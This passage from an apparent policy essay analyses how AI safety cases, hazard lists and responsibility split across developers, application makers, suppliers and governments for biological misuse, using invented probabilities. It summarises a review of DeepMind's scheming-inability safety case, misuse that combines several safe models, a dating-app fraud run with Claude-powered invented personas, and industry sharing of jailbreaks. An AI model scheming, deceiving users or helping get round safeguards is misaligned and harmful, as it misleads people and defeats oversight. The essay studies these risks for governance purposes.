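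So far, US policy has mostly left open models alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), since rescinded, applied only to certain closed models, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration left open models out of its review framework too. Thorlin's *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (2026) argues that recent court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open models. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) is somewhat more hopeful, arguing that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

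### Probabilities on the chain

The five-condition chain can show how much depends on each party. Suppose 1,000 people seriously attempt the prohibited project with the help of a model that its developer hosts. The following probabilities are invented:

| Condition | Probability | Main party |
|---|---|---|
| c: the capability is in the weights | 1 | Model developer |
| s: a reply that helps gets past the safeguards | 0.02 | Model developer |
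| a: nobody stops the account | 0.3 | Application maker |
| m: the person obtains the materials | 0.1 | Suppliers |
| d: society's defences fail | 0.5 | Government |

Multiplying them gives the chance that one attempt ends in the loss:

1 × 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0003

That is 0.3 losses per 1,000 attempts. If the developer publishes the weights, the safeguards and the account no longer stand in the way, so both s and a become 1:

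1 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

The figure rises to 50 losses per 1,000 attempts, about 167 times as many.

The same calculations show how requirements could pass inward. If a government wanted no more than 0.1 losses per 1,000 attempts on the hosted model, the developer could cut s to a third of its current value, or the application maker could do the same to a, or suppliers to m. The arithmetic doesn't show which option would be cheapest or fairest.

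If the developer published the weights and d stayed the same, suppliers would have to reduce m from 0.1 to 0.0006 to bring losses back to 0.3, letting through 6 of every 10,000 attempts instead of 1,000. The developer would in effect impose this requirement on companies that had no part in the decision and may not know about it.

### Why the levels are not independent

It is tempting for each party to measure its own probability and for somebody else to multiply the results. The multiplication is correct only if each number describes the attempts that got past the earlier conditions. Writing "|" for "given", the proper formula is

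P(L) = P(c) × P(s | c) × P(a | c, s) × P(m | c, s, a) × P(d | c, s, a, m)

A supplier that stops 90% of all suspicious buyers may stop far fewer of those who have already fooled an AI company twice. To see how much this matters, suppose one attempt in ten comes from a skilled person:

| | Skilled (1 in 10) | Unskilled (9 in 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.2 | 0 | 0.02 |
| a | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
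| m | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| d | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The averages are the same as before, so each party would report the same number. But all the losses now come from the skilled people:

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.004125

That is about 4.1 losses per 1,000 attempts, nearly 14 times the earlier figure. The rate with public weights is still 50 per 1,000, so keeping the weights private reduces losses by a factor of about 12, down from about 167 in the earlier estimate. Hosting is still much safer in this example, but a developer that multiplied the averages would greatly overstate how much safer it is.

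Shared technology can also link the levels. Engineers call it a *common mode failure* when several components fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they use the same software design. McDermid and colleagues expect two models trained on the same data to have similar limitations, so they are sceptical of safety cases that rely on one AI system to show that another is safe. If an application maker builds its account monitoring on the same model as the assistant, a disguise that gets past the safeguards may well get past the monitoring too. A single outside event, such as a faulty software update, could similarly switch off both the classifiers and the monitoring.

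Attackers' choices also connect the levels. If one product keeps closing their accounts, they may switch to a public model. If ten of the 1,000 did so and the public model were equally capable, they would add 0.5 expected losses, more than the 0.3 first calculated for all 1,000. The application maker would still see misuse of its product fall and could reasonably report an improvement.

### Using a claim at another boundary

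Safety cases often use a result from one boundary to support a decision at another. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how easy it is to lose track of the boundary. The company argued that the model lacked the ability to do severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need both exceptional stealth and awareness of its own situation to do such harm, and tests indicated that this model did not have both.

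*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) is the work of six reviewers who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised the safety case for setting out its argument unusually clearly. But DeepMind's paper contained no *system model*, an abstract description of what the case covers, so the reviewers could not tell whether tools and guardrails were inside its boundary.

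The environment was just as unclear, because the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. DeepMind also had not defined "severe harm" in the paper, so for their analysis the reviewers chose losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

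These gaps affect the conclusion because harm doesn't always require stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither incident involved concealment, and the damage depended on access to an important system and on the failure of ordinary checks. A test of the model's stealth can't show what access Google's staff will give it.

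In the notation used earlier, G is the claim that the model can't do severe harm, and A includes the tools and access it had in the tests. A team that gives the model new access might mistakenly still quote G, although A no longer holds. The same mistake occurs when an application maker adds a specialist database and still quotes tests that the developer ran without tools.

Claims can also go wrong when they pass from the application to the model. Suppose a company runs a model for a year, closes every suspicious account and finds no serious misuse. This is decent evidence about the application. If the company cites the clean record as a reason to publish the weights, it is relying on account controls that publication removes.

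Claims also expire. In its model card, DeepMind treats a result as valid for models it develops before the next regular test. The reviewers object that developers are working to increase situational awareness and some of the abilities that make up stealth, because these are also useful in a product. The reviewers want the safety case to explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

Lee and colleagues propose a shared registry where government agencies and auditors could look up checked safety cases and trace how they changed between versions. This would help an application maker notice that a claim was about an earlier version of a model. The registry would need to record the boundary and assumptions for each claim, because otherwise it would make claims easier to copy without showing where they apply.

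## Harms that fall outside every boundary

A registry could help companies reuse one another's safety claims correctly, but it can contain only claims that somebody has made. In the worked example, people can also die even when every claim is true and every party meets its own requirements. This happens if each party treats the conditions that lead to the deaths as another party's responsibility.

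### A test for missing harms

An analyst can find such a harm by writing down the conditions that lead to it and looking for each one on all four hazard lists. These should be the lists that companies and governments actually use, because an ideal list would leave nothing out. A condition is covered if some party has undertaken to prevent it, so a condition that appears on every list only as part of the environment is not covered.

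Let X be the set of conditions on the path to the loss, and let C₁ to C₄ be the conditions that the parties at each boundary have undertaken to prevent. The harm falls outside every boundary if

X ∩ (C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ C₃ ∪ C₄) = ∅

which means that none of the conditions in X is in any of the other four sets. One covered condition is enough to pass the test, since breaking the chain anywhere prevents the loss. The responsible party may still do its job badly, so the test finds missing duties but not neglected ones.

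A developer that writes "users may get further help elsewhere" in its safety case states an assumption honestly but leaves that help for another party to deal with. The analyst has to check that this party exists.

### Whether society contains everything

The societal boundary includes users, suppliers, police, hospitals and governments, so it may seem that nothing could fall outside it. But the boundary follows control, and three things can stay outside even the widest practical boundary:

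- **Private intent.** Someone who plans the prohibited project alone and tells nobody gives the police nothing to investigate until they place an order or make a mistake.
- **Published knowledge.** A journal can reject its next paper, but nobody can recall the textbooks and articles that people already own.
- **Conduct abroad.** A government can make suppliers in its own country screen their orders, but it can't usually do the same to suppliers elsewhere.

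Control over harms outside every boundary is a matter of degree. Fear of being caught deters some people, and foreign suppliers may adopt American screening rules to win American customers. The analyst can list what a party controls, such as investigating a reported threat, and treat the rest as part of the environment.

An analyst could also draw the boundary around the whole world. The resulting list might be complete, but no party has enough authority to act on all of it, so it would not make anyone responsible for addressing the hazards.

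### Three kinds of gap

Conditions can be missing from the lists for different reasons, which call for different remedies:

- **Out of reach:** nobody can change the state, or nobody can change it without defeating the purpose of the product.
- **Joint:** several parties could change the state together, but none of them can do so alone.
- **Unlisted:** one party could change the state, but no list includes it.

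The gaps that hazard lists miss can be very ordinary. At one iron and steel works, a signal that told transport workers about the state of the blast furnace stopped working. Either the furnace department or the transport department could have had it repaired, but each waited for the other to do it.

One harm may involve several kinds of gap. Because one unmet condition is enough to create a gap, it makes sense to classify the harm by whichever condition is easiest to change.

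### Help from several companies

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found that people can misuse several AI models together even when each model is safe on its own (*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, 2024). Somebody working on a prohibited project might therefore get help from several companies' models without receiving a reply that any of the companies would consider hazardous.

The harm can stay off each company's list even under the worst-case rule. In the earlier example, a person gets eight of the 20 pieces of knowledge for a step from one assistant. If the company behind the assistant assumes that the other 12 are available elsewhere, its eight complete the step, so supplying them goes on its list. But if those eight are ordinary facts that students and laboratories need, supplying them belongs to the necessary states, N(B), and the company has to take it off the list.

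This gap spans several providers. If a wider boundary contained all of them, somebody could add up what one person had received from each and see the combination. The companies would have to do this together, and governments would have to make sure that competition and privacy law allowed it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a fraud that used models from more than one provider. An app studio ran more than 20 dating apps in which invented people, powered by Anthropic's Claude, talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio used another provider's model to suggest replies for its human workers and an image model to make profile pictures. The deception was not visible in any single exchange. Anthropic banned the accounts and gave the details to the other providers.

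Companies can therefore close a joint gap once one of them notices it. But the fraud involved more than two million messages from Claude in those two weeks, which gave investigators plenty of evidence. One person asking ordinary biology questions would leave much less.

### A private copy and an unscreened order

Suppose somebody runs published weights on their own computer and buys materials from a supplier that doesn't screen its orders. The test gives these results:

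| Condition | Place on the lists | Who can still change it |
|---|---|---|
| The person holds a copy of the weights | On the developer's list before publication, now environment on all four | Nobody |
| The copy runs without safeguards or an account | Environment on all four | Nobody |
| The supplier fills the order without checking it | Environment on all four, if no law requires screening | The supplier or a legislature |
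| The person tells nobody about the plan | Environment on all four | Only the person |

According to Tse and colleagues, publishing a model's weights moves the capacity for oversight from the developer to the "downstream ecosystem", the people and companies that use the model. In this case the only downstream user is the attacker, so nobody is left to provide oversight.

Nobody can control the existing copy, but the supplier can still screen the order. The harm is therefore an unlisted gap, and Congress could close the American part of it by extending the screening duty beyond federally funded research. If the supplier is abroad, its own government would have to act. If suppliers operate in many countries, their governments would have to act together, because the buyer can move to whichever country has the weakest rules.

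Cloud companies may be able to help if the person rents computers, as many users of the largest models must. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) discusses identity checks on cloud customers, automated searches of selected customers' activity, and monitoring for unusual patterns of computing. Critics have called identity checks incompatible with privacy rules. Unusual patterns are also an uncertain sign of misuse, and questions about biology probably need less computing than the paper's example of searching software for flaws.

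### Teaching that serves a student and an attacker equally

Suppose two users ask an AI tutor the same question about how infections spread, and it gives them the same lesson. One wants to become a nurse, and the other is planning a prohibited project. The tutor's maker can't withhold the lesson without defeating the product's purpose.

The gap can't be closed while nobody can tell the two people apart. Anthropic faced a more advanced version of this problem in two cases of research on venoms and toxins. By design, its biological classifier largely let the work continue, because the same research could lead to medicines or to poisons. The company concluded that when it can't reliably identify a user's intent, a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". It now thinks it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted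 users.

Moving to the application boundary in this way works for specialised help, because few people need it and a company can check who they are. It works badly for school biology, because millions of people need the lesson and an attacker who really is a student would pass the check. Withholding the lesson would also achieve little, since the same material is in the school library.

A wider boundary includes conditions that come later on the path to the loss, though it can't make the lesson safe. The attacker still needs to get materials and avoid attention. Suppliers, police and health agencies would therefore be the ones who have to act, and they can do so without restricting what anybody learns.

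### People who had no say in the losses

Suppose a developer asks its customers and its own government which losses to prevent, and they agree on "an outbreak that kills at least 1,000 people in this country". An attack that kills 300 people in another country does not count as a loss under that definition. The developer therefore has no reason to trace the conditions that lead to such an attack, and its hazard list may omit them and still fully meet the developer's own standard.

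This is an unlisted gap, because the company could add the missing loss at any time. To close it, the group that chooses the losses has to widen. Widening only the system boundary would not be enough. An analyst who moved from the weights to the whole of society but kept the same definition of loss would find more ways to prevent large domestic outbreaks and still ignore the 300 deaths abroad. For the same reason, anyone who applies the test for missing harms should start from the people who could be hurt, not from the company's list of losses.

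Researchers have tried involving other people in the analysis. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), participants helped map a system, and their input later informed a full STPA. One of the losses the paper considers is that of a citizen's eligibility for benefits. This kind of exercise suits a public service whose users can come to a workshop. But a pandemic could reach almost anybody, so governments, including those of countries without large AI companies, would have to represent most of the people at risk.

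A common limit for all developers would only partly help. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing limits for biological and cyber misuse on expected harm. That would count small outbreaks as well as large ones, provided somebody included them among the scenarios. But one option in the paper is a number that could encompass the limits companies have already proposed. The starting point would then still be the companies' views on tolerable risk, and the people in the other country would have had no say.

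### A later model from another company

A hazard list can also become wrong while the product stays the same. Suppose an assistant supplies eight of the 20 pieces of knowledge a person needs for a step, and nobody can get the other 12. Its maker correctly concludes that the assistant doesn't complete the step. A year later, another company releases a more capable model that supplies the missing 12. K, the set of pieces the person lacks and can't get elsewhere, shrinks from 20 to eight, and the old assistant now supplies all eight.

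This differs from the supplier's update that Lee and colleagues describe, because the two companies have no contract and may be competitors. The newer company has no duty to warn the older one and may not know which of the older assistant's answers matter. Jones and colleagues advise developers to keep testing a model as long as it is in use, since any new release could create new risks.

If the older company still hosts its assistant, it could withhold some of the eight answers, perhaps specialised ones that had seemed harmless while the rest were missing. But the hazard isn't on its list, so it has no reason to look again. Widening the boundary to include other companies' releases would give it one, though it would have to repeat its analysis and the newer company would have to disclose enough about its model's abilities. If the older company had published its model's weights, it could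 no longer withhold the answers, and only the newer company or the parties outside both products could prevent the harm.

### Sharing incidents and accounts

Joint gaps call for shared information, and a working scheme already exists. Member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have piloted the sharing. They exchange three kinds of information:

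- flaws in models, including ways past their safeguards
- threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum credits the scheme with concrete improvements but gives no figures for them. Sharing a jailbreak is useful when it works on several companies' models. Sharing information about dangerous capabilities could also help a company learn that another firm's model has made its own hazard list obsolete.

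The scheme works less well when someone gets help from several assistants. A person who asks each one ordinary questions hasn't broken a safeguard, entered a system without permission or revealed a new capability. The agreement allows members to share information about possible attackers, but a company first needs a reason to suspect someone.

If companies shared accounts with each other on weaker evidence, most of the accounts would belong to innocent people because attackers are so rare, just as most conversations that a biology classifier blocks are harmless. An account may also have more than one user. In one of its biology cases, Anthropic found that a single account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. If two companies matched such accounts, they could easily combine questions from people who had never met.

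Companies can act more confidently when an investigation has found something serious. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts in its five biology cases and shared its findings with government authorities and other AI companies. Combining weak signals from different companies would probably require a neutral body that could compare their records without passing innocent users' conversations to rival firms.

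The Frontier Model Forum separates voluntary sharing from *incident reporting*, a formal notice to an authority after a defined event, and from *incident response*, the work of containing the damage. It warns that companies will share less if sharing automatically triggers a duty to report, that a broad reporting duty can bury serious cases among trivial ones, and that receiving reports doesn't give an authority the capacity to act. The Forum's members have an interest in light reporting duties, but the last warning applies whatever their motives. In the societal hazard, nobody is "in a position" to stop the attacker if the report goes to an office without the staff to read it.

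Child protection shows how long such difficulties can last. Specialists interviewed for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) work in a field where sharing is well established, yet the paper reports continuing trouble in sharing tools and data between hotlines, police and companies. Those organisations can at least exchange digital fingerprints of known illegal images, but no equivalent exists for a set of ordinary biology answers that becomes dangerous only in combination.

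### The Paris Call

Governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The signatories accepted that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They committed to information sharing, incident reporting and early warning systems, including between AI companies.

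The details of the commitment are weaker. The signatories recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but they set no deadline for deciding and name no body to receive alerts. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that they also did not agree on shared risk limits, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down models, but only for operations "within their control", which excludes models that other people run from their own copies of published weights.

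Another weakness is limited membership. Government.nl lists nine governments and nine companies, while Stanciuc counted six and ten. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI take part in both the Call and the Forum's pilot. No Chinese developer is in either, although Chinese companies publish some of the most capable open models. The Forum plans to try sharing alerts with other leading AI companies. Until it does, somebody could combine help from a member's assistant with help from a company that receives none of the alerts.

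### Reviewing the assumptions

Regular review is the most direct remedy for a list that another company's model has made obsolete. A fixed timetable is easy to enforce, but a yearly review could leave a list wrong for months after an important release. A safer policy would keep the timetable and add earlier reviews after events such as a new model, a change in screening law or a serious incident.

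A company could choose the triggers using the risk models in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which connect measurable indicators, such as benchmark scores, to estimates of expected harm. It could decide in advance to repeat its analysis when any available model passes a certain score. This depends on the score being a good guide to what people can do, and the laboratory trial with novices gives reason for caution.

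Tse and colleagues judge open models by four factors: the model's capability, who might misuse it, where others deploy it and society's resilience. The last three can change while the weights stay the same. A developer that has already published its weights can't reduce the danger by reviewing them, but it can warn suppliers and health agencies that the danger has grown.

### Owning a risk and accepting it

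Making a named party responsible for an unlisted gap is a sensible remedy. If a legislature makes one agency responsible for unscreened orders, that agency can't assume somebody else is dealing with them. Joint gaps also need someone responsible for the total. Suppose a common limit allows each developer to add one expected death a year. If 20 developers each reach the limit and their contributions simply add up, the total is 20 expected deaths a year, and nobody has broken a rule. Only a party that can see all 20 estimates and demand changes could take responsibility for that total, which suggests a government or an international body.

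Assigning a gap to an owner makes less sense when the owner can't close it. If a government made the tutor's maker answer for every later misuse of an ordinary biology lesson, the maker could reduce the risk only by making the tutor teach less. It would probably protect itself by refusing questions from honest pupils, and this would harm them more than it would hinder an attacker, who could find the same material in a library. Suppliers and police might also become less careful because the risk appeared to be someone else's responsibility. On this argument, it is better for society to accept the remaining risk openly than to assign it to a party that can't reduce it.

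The argument is persuasive for school biology, but companies could easily apply it too broadly. A developer might call a risk unavoidable when it is only expensive to reduce, or when the developer gave up control by publishing the model's weights. A developer that publishes weights should have to justify that decision based on the options it had at the time.

The people at risk, or someone who represents them, must also accept the risk. For the prohibited project, a public body should record which risk remains, why no party can reasonably reduce it, and what would reopen the decision. The same body can assign a health agency to watch for an outbreak and prepare hospitals without blaming the agency for a lesson it could not have prevented.
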